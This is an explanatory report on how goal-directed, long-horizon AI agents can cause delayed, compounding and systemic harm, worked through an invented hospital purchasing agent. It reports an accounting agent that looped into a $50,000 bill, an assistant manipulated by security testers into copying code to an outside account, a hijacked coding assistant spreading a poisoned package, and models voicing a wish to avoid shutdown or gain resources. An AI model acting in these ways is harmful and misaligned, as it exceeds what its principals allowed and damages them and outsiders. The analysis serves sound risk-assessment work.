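# Goal-directedness and long-horizon planning as sources of compounding and systemic harm

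## The claim that persistent goals and long plans make harm accumulate

A goal-directed AI system keeps working towards an objective, and one that plans over a long horizon chooses today's action for its consequences weeks, months or years away. Some researchers hold that systems with both properties can do a kind of harm that ordinary software faults do not. They say this harm arrives late, builds up from actions that look harmless individually, and spreads through a market or an institution. The claim applies most to AI systems that companies leave running, where people rarely check each action before it takes effect.

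An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that receives a goal, chooses its own steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system. Anthropic's guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) covers agents that run indefinitely. They sleep most of the time, wake when an event arrives, work without direct supervision and save what happened for the next time they wake. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes agents whose tasks take weeks, most of it spent waiting for people and suppliers. Agents already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Their competence is uneven. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that serves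 models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Many companies also limit what agents can do on their own. Agents run grid-planning simulations at Duke Energy and prepare credit memos at DBS Bank, but people make the final decisions at both, according to *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026).

### Four characteristics of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, made the claim at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The 22 authors decline to treat agency as something a system either has or lacks. They name four characteristics and hold that a system has more agency the more of them it shows, particularly in combination:

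- **Underspecification:** how far the system can accomplish a goal from its operators or designers without their spelling out how.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world with no human stepping in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its designers built or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, to predict over a long time horizon, or both.

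The paper uses a literature review as an example. With a search engine, the user types the queries, reads the papers, follows the bibliographies and writes the notes. A more agentic system takes the topic and does all of this itself, so the user no longer chooses which papers count. A factory robot can work for a long time without an operator, but its actions affect only the product in front of it. The paper therefore classes it as autonomous but not agentic.

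None of this concerns consciousness, and the paper insists that humans remain responsible. It compares a developer to an employer held liable for negligent hiring when an employee hurts someone. It uses the word "agency" to counter what it sees as a common belief that developers fully control what their systems do. It also distinguishes agency from bugs, because a system that works well can still reach its goal in a way nobody foresaw.

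Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used the same four characteristics in *The AI Agent Index* to decide which of the systems then available counted as agents, and catalogued 67. They sensibly dropped the word "quantifiable" from goal-directedness, since many agents get their goal in plain English, with no number attached. Goal-directedness in this wider sense is the degree to which a system acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular objective.

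A system can be called an agent without planning far ahead, though. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) requires long-term planning of the 30 systems it includes, but in practice this means that a system can reliably make three tool calls by itself and work from a high-level task without step-by-step instructions. A program could meet that requirement without planning more than a few minutes ahead.

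### Systemic and delayed harm

Chan and colleagues call a harm systemic when it is "pervasively embedded in society", and delayed when its cause has no immediate impact. The first definition is too strict for judging a single agent. A more workable definition of systemic harm is harm that spreads through a market, institution or society, beyond a single user or transaction.

The EU AI Act's term "systemic risk" is easy to confuse with systemic harm as Chan and colleagues describe it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) summarises the Act's term as risk to such things as public health, safety and fundamental rights, with harms that can spread rapidly along the value chain. The Act presumes such risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, among other triggers. A slow harm from a small model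 could therefore be systemic in Chan and colleagues' sense even though the model falls below that threshold. Gipiškis and colleagues also distinguish harms from risk sources, which are anything that can give rise to risk. Goal-directedness and long plans are risk sources, so showing that an agent pursues its goal persistently does not establish any harm.

Chan and colleagues argue that even a system that makes only low-stakes decisions can cause systemic and delayed harm, because no single action seems to matter but "in aggregate, the outcomes can be destructive, long-lasting, and hard to fix". Their example is a rent-setting algorithm that may have helped raise housing costs across the United States. If they are right, a reviewer who checks each action separately will approve them all and miss the harm.

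Small effects can add up without persistent goals or long plans, as long as a system acts often enough and nobody intervenes. The paper more or less concedes this in its discussion of social media. It says that many of the suspected harms there involve no algorithm trained to act over long time horizons, and that the evidence for many of them is mixed.

A second argument gives planning its own causal role. It concerns recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward actions that raise some measure. If the measure is engagement over months, the system has an incentive to change what users like and believe, because changed users may engage more later. A system rewarded only for the next click would not have this incentive. Chan and colleagues cite several papers that show the incentive, but they describe measuring the effect in real recommenders as an open problem.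 This argument is about goals and plans much more directly than the aggregation argument, which covers a great many systems, but in 2023 it had little evidence from systems in use.

Much of the paper defends a forecast that developers would build more agentic systems and companies would deploy them. It grants that language models of the time planned poorly, but argues that scaling up existing methods would probably lengthen the horizons over which systems could act. The agents of late 2026 confirm the forecast, so it no longer needs much defence, though the claim that harm would accumulate as a result still needs defending.

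### Where instrumental goals come in

The paper sorts its anticipated harms into three groups. The first is systemic and delayed harms. The second is collective disempowerment, in which people either hand decisions over to the systems or see power concentrate among those who build them. The paper discusses instrumental goals, which are useful as steps towards other goals, only in the third group, "Harms Yet To Be Identified".

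Chan and colleagues' evidence on that point is a 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues, in which more reinforcement learning could make a language model more often express a wish to gain wealth or avoid shutdown, with no apparent instruction to do so. Chan and colleagues take the result as one more reason for caution, but they warn against overstating it, because a model can express such a goal without pursuing it in the world. Readers who cite their paper as support for power-seeking AI are therefore relying on its most tentative part, and the paper's argument about systemic and delayed harm does not depend on that part.

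The rival line of thought centres on instrumental goals. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general thesis instrumental convergence. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same means, such as resources and continued operation, because these serve a wide range of final goals.

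The first group of harms in Chan and colleagues' paper requires a sociotechnical account, which explains harm by how a system interacts with the people, incentives and institutions around it. This account and instrumental convergence can both be true, and Chan and colleagues cite Omohundro without hostility. However, an assessor who suspects instrumental convergence will examine how more money, access or time would help the agent achieve its goals, while one who holds the sociotechnical account will ask who else uses the same system, what its owner rewards and who bears the harm.

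### A purchasing agent for 20 hospitals

In an invented example, a group of 20 hospitals hands its purchasing to an AI agent and tells it to cut yearly supply costs. The agent places 200 orders a day, or 73,000 a year. It keeps notes between sessions and can sign two-year supply contracts.

Most of this is realistic. Prakash's article centers on a stock-ordering agent that gets quotes, chooses a supplier, places the order and tracks it until the goods arrive. A procurement manager approves the price before that agent orders anything. The hospital agent has no such approval step, and according to PYMNTS, companies are still working out how much authority to give purchasing software.

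The description shows that the agent has three of the four characteristics. The hospitals specified a result but not a method, the agent places orders with no person in between, and it works towards a single figure. The description doesn't show whether the agent has the fourth, planning far ahead, because it could run for a year and still choose every order by that day's price.

The instruction and the contracts also cover different periods. A contract that the agent signs on 1 October runs for three months of the year that the hospitals will judge and for 21 months after it. If the price starts low and rises steeply later, an agent that plans only to December will sign, because it ignores the later costs, and the hospitals will be harmed later because the plan was too short. An agent that plans three years ahead might turn down that contract but steer orders so that one supplier comes to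 depend on the hospitals and has to accept their terms. A longer horizon can therefore prevent one kind of delayed harm while making another possible, which is a reason to distrust any simple rule that longer plans are worse.

The remaining terms are easiest to take in with the hospitals in view.

| Term | Meaning | In the hospital case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning horizon | How far ahead the consequences reach that a system takes into account when it chooses an action | Whether next year's prices affect today's choice of supplier |
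| Run length | How long a system operates before anyone stops or resets it, whatever its planning horizon | The whole year |
| Error compounding | The growing chance that a task fails as mistakes add up or feed later mistakes over many steps | A wrong pack size gets into the notes and later orders repeat it |
| Harm compounding | Growth over time in the damage to people or institutions, which can occur even if every step works as intended | Correct, cheap orders drain sales from a small glove maker; it closes, and prices rise for other buyers too |
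| Environment shaping | Changing the surroundings, including people, suppliers, rules or data, in ways that alter later options | Fewer firms bid for the next contract |
| Lock-in | A state that people could still leave, but at a cost that rises the longer it lasts | Each month more nurses train on one maker's infusion pumps |
| Irreversible harm | Harm after which nobody can restore the earlier state | A patient dies during a shortage |
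| Propensity | What a model tends to do when it has a choice, as distinct from what it is able to do | Which contract it signs when a one-year and a two-year offer cost the same |

Other writers use some of these terms differently. In Anthropic's guide, a "run" is one waking stretch, perhaps a few minutes of work, whereas run length in the table covers the whole cycle, including sleep, because the stored notes carry over from one waking to the next. Prakash notes in a footnote that "long horizon" in his article does not mean how long an agent can work without interruption, which is what a common benchmark for the leading models measures.

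### The questions an assessor must answer

Developers seldom publish the answers an assessor needs. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues looked for safety information on the 30 agents in their study and found nothing public for 135 of 240 entries. Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself. Assessors therefore have to answer most of the questions themselves. The order of the questions matters because assessors need to know what an agent pursues before they can work out what it stands to gain, and which harms would be permanent before they can choose sensible limits.

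1. Is the worry that the agent will make mistakes, or that damage will grow even if it makes none?
2. What does the agent in fact pursue, and how far ahead does it plan?
3. Given that goal and that horizon, would more money, access or authority help it?
4. When a test offers it resources or authority that nobody granted, does it take them?
5. How does its behaviour change over weeks and months of operation?
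6. By what path could its small actions add up across suppliers, patients and other hospitals?
7. Does the agent's own goal-seeking explain the harm better than its setting does, or do both contribute?
8. Which of the possible harms could the hospitals undo, at what cost and until when?
9. What would they have to record now in order to notice a harm that appears in two years?
10. If such a harm does appear, how could anyone show that the agent caused it?
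11. What limits on planning horizon, run length and contract terms would prevent the worst of it, and what would the hospitals give up in exchange?

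## Separating accumulating errors from accumulating harm

People who worry about long-running agents often say that small problems compound, without specifying whether they mean errors or harm. An assessor has to know which is meant, because making tasks fail less often can let more damage build up.

### How a small error rate ruins a long task

Suppose an agent makes a mistake on each step with probability *e*, each step is independent of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes a task of *n* steps with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time.

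The probability of success falls to half when (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.5, which gives *n* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *e*). That is about 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same formula and draw an optimistic conclusion from it. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on a single step looks trivial on a test of short tasks, but it lets a model finish tasks ten times as long. Progress on short tests can therefore seem to be slowing while the length of task a model can finish grows quickly.

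The formula only makes sense for a chain of steps in which one mistake spoils the result. At an error rate of 0.1%, the hospital purchasing agent would get all 200 of a day's orders right 82% of the time and would almost never get every order in a year right. But 73 wrong orders out of 73,000 don't make the year a failure if someone notices and corrects each one. The formula fits the steps within one purchase (getting quotes, choosing a supplier, ordering, tracking delivery) much better than it fits a year of separate purchases.

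### When one mistake leads to more

Sinha and colleagues showed that real models don't have a constant error rate. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied both the knowledge and the plan, so a model could fail only by carrying out the steps incorrectly.

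The experiment used two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, at sizes from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. All except the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts by turn 15. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns.

The models' error rate rose as the task went on, which could have been due to the growing length of the conversation or to the models' own earlier mistakes in it. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even after a history with no errors, so length alone lowers accuracy. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers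 call this second effect self-conditioning. They suspect that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since the most likely continuation of a history full of errors contains more errors.

Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, were less accurate after a history with errors. Reasoning prevented this drop in accuracy, at least on this task. Qwen3 models that wrote out their thinking before answering were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. A separate test measured the largest number of steps a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Of two models from 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

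I would be wrong to treat this as settled for agents that keep notes.

The researchers noticed that the reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why wrong answers did not cause further errors. An agent that works from stored notes has to refer back to them, and a wrong pack size in the hospital agent's notes will look like a fact. The task was also artificial, since its scoring counted any mistake as failure, while a real agent can choose among many actions and sometimes repair a mistake. However, the researchers also found self-conditioning on three more realistic agent benchmarks.

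Self-conditioning affects how badly runs fail more than how often they fail, because an agent that has made no mistakes has none to react to. If the error rate in a 100-step task is 1% but jumps to 10% after the first mistake, 37% of runs are flawless, as before. But the runs that go wrong now contain 6.8 mistakes on average, compared with 1.6 if the rate had stayed at 1%. The average across all runs is 4.3 mistakes, which obscures the difference between flawless runs and those that go wrong.

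### Damage from an agent that makes no mistakes

Suppose an agent never makes a mistake but does one unit of harm a day. In the hospital case, a unit might be one day's lost sales at the small glove maker. After a year the harm totals 365 units, which is a lot, but it has not compounded.

Harm compounds if, left unrepaired, it causes more harm. For example, lost sales might force the glove maker to raise its prices, which would lose it other customers. If each day adds one unit of harm and the outstanding harm grows by 1% a day, the total after *n* days is (1.01ⁿ − 1) / 0.01, or about 3,678 units after 365 days. The 1% is an assumption, and a real rate would be hard to measure.

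This kind of growth is hard to see early on. After 30 days, the total is 35 units with compounding and 30 without it. By the end of the year, the harm done in those first 30 days has grown to 975 units, more than a quarter of the total.

The total harm depends on how quickly people repair it. If they repair 3% of the outstanding harm each day while it grows by 1%, the total levels off at 50 units. If they repair only 0.5% a day, it passes 1,000 units within the year. An assessor should ask whether people repair harm faster than it grows, which depends largely on feedback in the society around the agent.

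Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, applies a similar argument to banks. An agent pursuing its assigned goal may act unexpectedly and create a vulnerability that is hard to spot at the time. The problem can then compound as the agent keeps working in the bank's systems.

Harm can also grow from a single mistake by an AI system, even if the system makes no others. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security business, describes an attacker who hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant at a software company. The assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned. After the developer's machine installed it, the attacker released a worm that copied itself across about 100 of the company's code repositories. The worm later infected a second employee through a package in the company's own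 collection.

### Why a more reliable agent can do more harm

If an agent does one unit of harm on every step and stops at its first mistake, it takes an average of 1 + (1 − *e*) + (1 − *e*)² + … = 1/*e* steps, where *e* is the error rate per step. So on average it does 100 units of harm at an error rate of 1%, and 1,000 at 0.1%.

| Error rate per step | Chance of 100 steps without a mistake | Steps at which success falls to half | Average harm before the agent stops |
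| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 37% | 69 | 100 units |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 | 1,000 units |
| 0.01% | 99% | about 6,930 | 10,000 units |

At 200 orders a day, the least reliable of these agents would last half a day and the most reliable would last 50 days.

The result assumes that correct steps do the harm and that mistakes stop the agent. If mistakes do the harm and the agent keeps running after them, a tenfold cut in the error rate cuts the harm tenfold. If the hospitals instead stop the agent after a fixed period, its reliability makes little difference to the harm from its correct orders. So if a vendor shows that a new version makes a tenth as many mistakes, the hospitals can worry less about wrong pack sizes but have no reason to worry less about the glove maker.

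### Scattered failures and consistent ones

An error rate also doesn't show whether the mistakes all go in the same direction. Suppose the right daily order is 100 boxes of gloves. One agent always orders 120. Another orders 80 half the time and 120 the other half, so its orders are always wrong but average out to the right amount. Both agents have the same average squared error, 400.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this distinction to ask how more capable AI systems will fail. They ran the same model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

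Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how far its results spread around that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". This share is 0 for the agent that always orders 120 boxes and 1 for the agent that alternates.

For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the split that works on probabilities. Here *y* is the right answer, *f* is the model's probabilities on one run, and *f̄* is the normalised geometric average of *f* over all runs. Bias² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *f̄* from *y*, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Variance is the average divergence of *f* from *f̄*. Two other versions of the split gave similar results.

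The frontier models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and the researchers used the Qwen3 family to study the effect of size. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. The work covered five kinds of material:

- **Multiple-choice questions:** GPQA, which tests scientific reasoning, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge.
- **Coding:** SWE-bench, in which agents fix real software problems and unit tests check the result.
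- **Safety questions:** questions about matters such as being disconnected, both with answer options and without. Without options there was no right answer to measure bias against, so the researchers measured only how much the meaning of the answers varied.
- **A synthetic task:** small models that the researchers trained to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.
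- **A survey:** separate groups of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence and by coherence.

The clearest result is that, on every task, the longer the frontier models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, although their accuracy was similar. The difficulty of the question therefore can't be the whole explanation, but this doesn't prove that length causes incoherence, because a model might take longer once an attempt has already gone wrong.

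Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy MMLU questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In the synthetic task, bias fell much faster than variance as models got larger, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. Survey respondents also judged the more intelligent entities to be less coherent, but I give this little weight because it is evidence about impressions.

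 Larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

Averaging helped more. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Agents that act in the world can rarely do this, because actions such as the hospital agent's signing of a contract can't be repeated and averaged.

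Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their results are evidence against the idea of an agent that steadily works towards a hidden aim of its own, although they come from 2025 models and mostly from tasks with clear right answers.

Error-incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance, is weaker evidence about how much harm to expect, because it can rise while bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 60 to 5 and variance from 40 to 15, incoherence rises from 40% to 75% even though total error has fallen by four fifths.

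Consistent errors also often add up to more than random errors of the same size. Over 73,000 orders, an agent that always orders 20 boxes too many leaves the hospitals with 1.46 million surplus boxes. If each order is instead randomly 20 boxes over or 20 under, the typical net difference is about 5,400. A small bias can therefore matter more over a year than a large variance. This holds only when the effects of opposite errors cancel out, which they don't if a patient needs supplies on Monday and the surplus arrives on Tuesday.

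The researchers raise the most important limit themselves. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. They believe their tasks had no meaningful gap of the second kind, but they worry that where such a gap exists, it will come to dominate as models get better at everything else. The hospitals' instruction has this gap because it mentions costs but not the survival of suppliers. An agent that followed it perfectly would make no error by the instruction's standard, and the glove maker would still close. The study therefore gives little reason to worry less about agents that competently pursue a badly chosen goal.

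### The accounting agent that cost $50,000

*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, September 2026) describes an incident from Mandiant's report, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives more detail. A global financial-services provider used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent could read and change the company's billing databases. It came across a corrupted null value, an entry that should have marked an empty field. Its tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the problem. It made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

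No attacker was involved. Churchill, whose company runs its own unattended agents, writes that the agent did "exactly what it was built to do" and attributes the problem to the lack of limits on what it could do. That goes a little too far, since the data was corrupt, a tool failed and the agent responded badly to both. But the first fault only started the trouble, and the bill grew because the agent kept making calls, at more than four a second and roughly $3 each. If it had stopped at the first failed call, the cost would have been a few dollars.

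The case is therefore a mixture of error and persistent pursuit of a goal. It is a weak example of compounding harm, because the bill grew by about the same amount with each call. It also didn't require long-term planning, as the whole episode took less than an hour. Churchill recommends a spending limit that the system checks before each paid action, which would have worked well here. The same limit would not protect the glove maker, because every order that hurts it is cheap and within budget.

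A single incident also can't show whether the agent would loop consistently or only by chance. To find out, the company could restore a copy of the ledger, break the formatting tool again and run the agent 30 times. If it looped every time, the fault would be bias in Hägele and colleagues' sense. If it looped once and asked for help in the other 29 runs, the fault would be mostly variance, and a few ordinary tests before launch could easily have missed it.

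### Signs that tell the two apart

An assessor should first rule out an attack, because an attack can leave a log with no obvious mistakes. Pogorelec describes a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. The assistant then used its legitimate permissions to copy sensitive code to an outside account that the testers controlled.

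Once the assessor has ruled out an attack, the same checks give different results for accumulating errors and accumulating harm. The assessor can do the first check on paper and should try the others on a copy of the system or for a limited period.

| Check | If mistakes are accumulating | If harm is accumulating without mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave out the damage that logged mistakes caused | Little damage remains | Most of the damage remains |
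| Clear the agent's notes and history but keep its goal | The error rate drops back towards its starting level | The damage continues at about the same pace |
| Switch to a more reliable model | The damage falls | The damage stays the same, or grows because the agent runs for longer |
| Pause the agent | New mistakes stop | Existing damage may keep growing |
| See who bears the cost | Mainly the hospitals, through wrong or missing orders | Often outsiders, such as suppliers and other buyers |

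No single row is conclusive. A wrong order can hurt a supplier, and the worm at the software company kept spreading after one bad recommendation. Mixed results may mean that both processes are happening, in which case the hospitals should estimate the damage from each separately.

The checks also work poorly in the first weeks, when 35 units of harm are hard to distinguish from 30. The hospitals can make the difference easier to detect by recording, before the agent places its first order, how many firms bid for each contract, what they charge and how much of their business comes from the hospitals.

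## Describing what a system pursues and how far ahead it plans

Someone who calls the hospital purchasing agent a "long-horizon" system might mean that its tasks take many steps, that it plans far ahead, that it runs all year or that it remembers earlier sessions. An agent can have any one of these properties without the others. An assessor should describe each property separately and find out what the agent actually pursues before judging what harm it might do.

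### Four meanings of "long-horizon"

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long-running agents and found that researchers often confuse long-horizon tasks, long context and long-term memory. A task is long-horizon if it takes many decisions or actions to complete. A model has a long context if it can take in a lot of text at once. A system has long-term memory if information from one session is still available in later ones. For example, an assistant that only remembers a user's preferences has long-term memory but doesn't do long-horizon tasks.

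Context length mostly affects how well an agent works. Planning horizon and run length matter more for delayed harm, so they replace it in this comparison of four invented systems:

| System | Steps in one task | Planning horizon | Run length | Memory between sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Script that backs up a database every night | 3 | None | 10 years | None |
| Assistant that remembers a user's diet | 1 | One reply | Months | Yes |
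| Chess program | About 40 moves | 10 moves | One game | None |
| Agent that signs a ten-year lease | 12 | Unknown | 5 minutes | None |

The script runs for a decade but does no planning, because it executes the same commands regardless of the results. The leasing agent finishes in five minutes but commits its owner to a ten-year lease. Signing the lease doesn't show that the agent planned that far ahead, since it may have compared only the first month's rent. None of the four columns covers the length of the lease, so an assessor should also record the longest commitment an agent can make.

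### The discount factor

In reinforcement learning, developers often use a number between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ (gamma), to set how much later rewards count. A reward *t* steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, so the system learns to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If every reward is 1, the sum of rewards discounted by γ per step is S = 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1 + γS. Solving for S gives 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. It is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

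Rewards lose weight gradually with distance and still count at the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, a reward at the effective horizon, 100 steps away, counts 37% as much as an immediate one. The horizon is measured in steps, so its length in time depends on how long each step lasts. For an agent that places 200 orders a day, a discount factor of 0.99 per order gives an effective horizon of half a day, while 0.99 per day gives 100 days.

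A small change in γ can reverse a decision. Suppose a supplier offers the hospitals $50,000 off today if they pay an extra $100,000 one year from now. The agent accepts if γ is 0.99 per day, because the later cost then counts as about $2,600, but declines if γ is 0.999, because the cost counts as about $69,000.

An agent that works from a written instruction usually has no stated discount factor, but an assessor can estimate one from its choices. If the agent is equally willing to save $100 today or $200 in a year, then γ³⁶⁵ = 0.5, so γ is about 0.998 per day and the effective horizon is about 527 days. The assessor should present such choices in a copy of the ordering system, because an agent's answers to a questionnaire may not match what it does at work.

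### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. Their main example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

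1. List what the mouse observes (where the cheese is), what it chooses (left or right) and what its goal might be (getting the cheese).
2. For each possible success rate, work out the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and how good it is at reaching it.
3. Find which of these behaviours best predicts the real mouse. Here it is moving towards the cheese 80% of the time.
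4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the mouse's actual moves, and subtract the same figure for a coin toss.

The prediction scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 and the coin toss scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids it also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its moves just as well. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

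The maximum score rises with the number of choices an agent makes. An agent that makes 200 two-way choices can score up to 139, so raw scores don't allow a fair comparison between agents that make different numbers of choices.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world with a cliff and wind. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell, even for an agent that played perfectly, when they made the goal easier by counting more squares as success, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming at it. When the algorithm had to find a goal itself, the score stayed high because the algorithm found a narrower goal that fitted the same behaviour, which was to reach the nearest successful square.

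The hospitals have the same problem. On most orders, the cheapest offer this year is also the cheapest over three years, so the agent's record fits both goals. The hospitals can tell which goal the agent is pursuing only from orders where the two goals lead to different choices.

According to one of the paper's theorems, if an agent can affect next week's state of the world only through tomorrow's, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An assessor can therefore find signs of a distant goal early, but those signs don't show whether tomorrow's state is the agent's final goal or a step towards a later one.

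Computing the measure requires running different behaviours in the agent's environment, so logs alone are not enough. The score also depends on which result the assessor examines, so an agent may score near zero if the assessor doesn't think of the one it pursues. A high score doesn't imply planning, since the nightly backup script would score the maximum for the goal of having a backup.

### How fully a model uses its abilities

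An agent can also miss a goal because it lacks the ability to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from effort. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

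A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if the result was poor.

In one of their tasks, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%. Averaging 16 measurements would cut that error to a quarter of its size. The researchers tested each model's measuring ability separately by asking it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by an agent that made the same estimation errors but otherwise chose the best blocks. In other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with 20% of their actions going wrong.

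The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure more, and built a suboptimal tower anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell well short of what it could do.

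The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. But all the tasks used toy blocks, and much stronger models have since replaced all eight. A low score can also mean that a model is pursuing an additional goal, such as giving the short answers its training rewarded.

The two measures can give very different scores. Suppose a mouse always follows its nose, but its nose is right only 60% of the time. The mouse scores 1 on Everitt and colleagues' measure because it makes full use of its poor nose, but 0.02 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure when that is calculated from the cheese's true position. Assessors who quote a goal-directedness score therefore have to say which measure they used.

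*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, as it navigated grids of different sizes. The model did worse on larger and more cluttered grids, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so it was responding to the task rather than to quirks of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. The key may simply have distracted it, though an observer could read this behaviour as a drive to collect resources.

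The researchers also trained probes, small programs that decode information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid and plans several moves long. The internal activity held more of the longer plan before the model wrote out its reasoning, and mainly the next move afterwards. This is the most direct evidence of a planning horizon in any of these studies, though it comes from one small model in a simple world. The hospitals could repeat the test only with access to their model's internal activity.

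### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known figure with "horizon" in its name. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of this form:

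Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the human's time, *h* is the time horizon and *k* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's latest update, from 20 November, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of the tasks the leading models can finish, measured by how long a person would take, doubles every 3.6 months. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put that length at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Models do less well when a task calls for judgement. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models designed evaluations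 for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while errors in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

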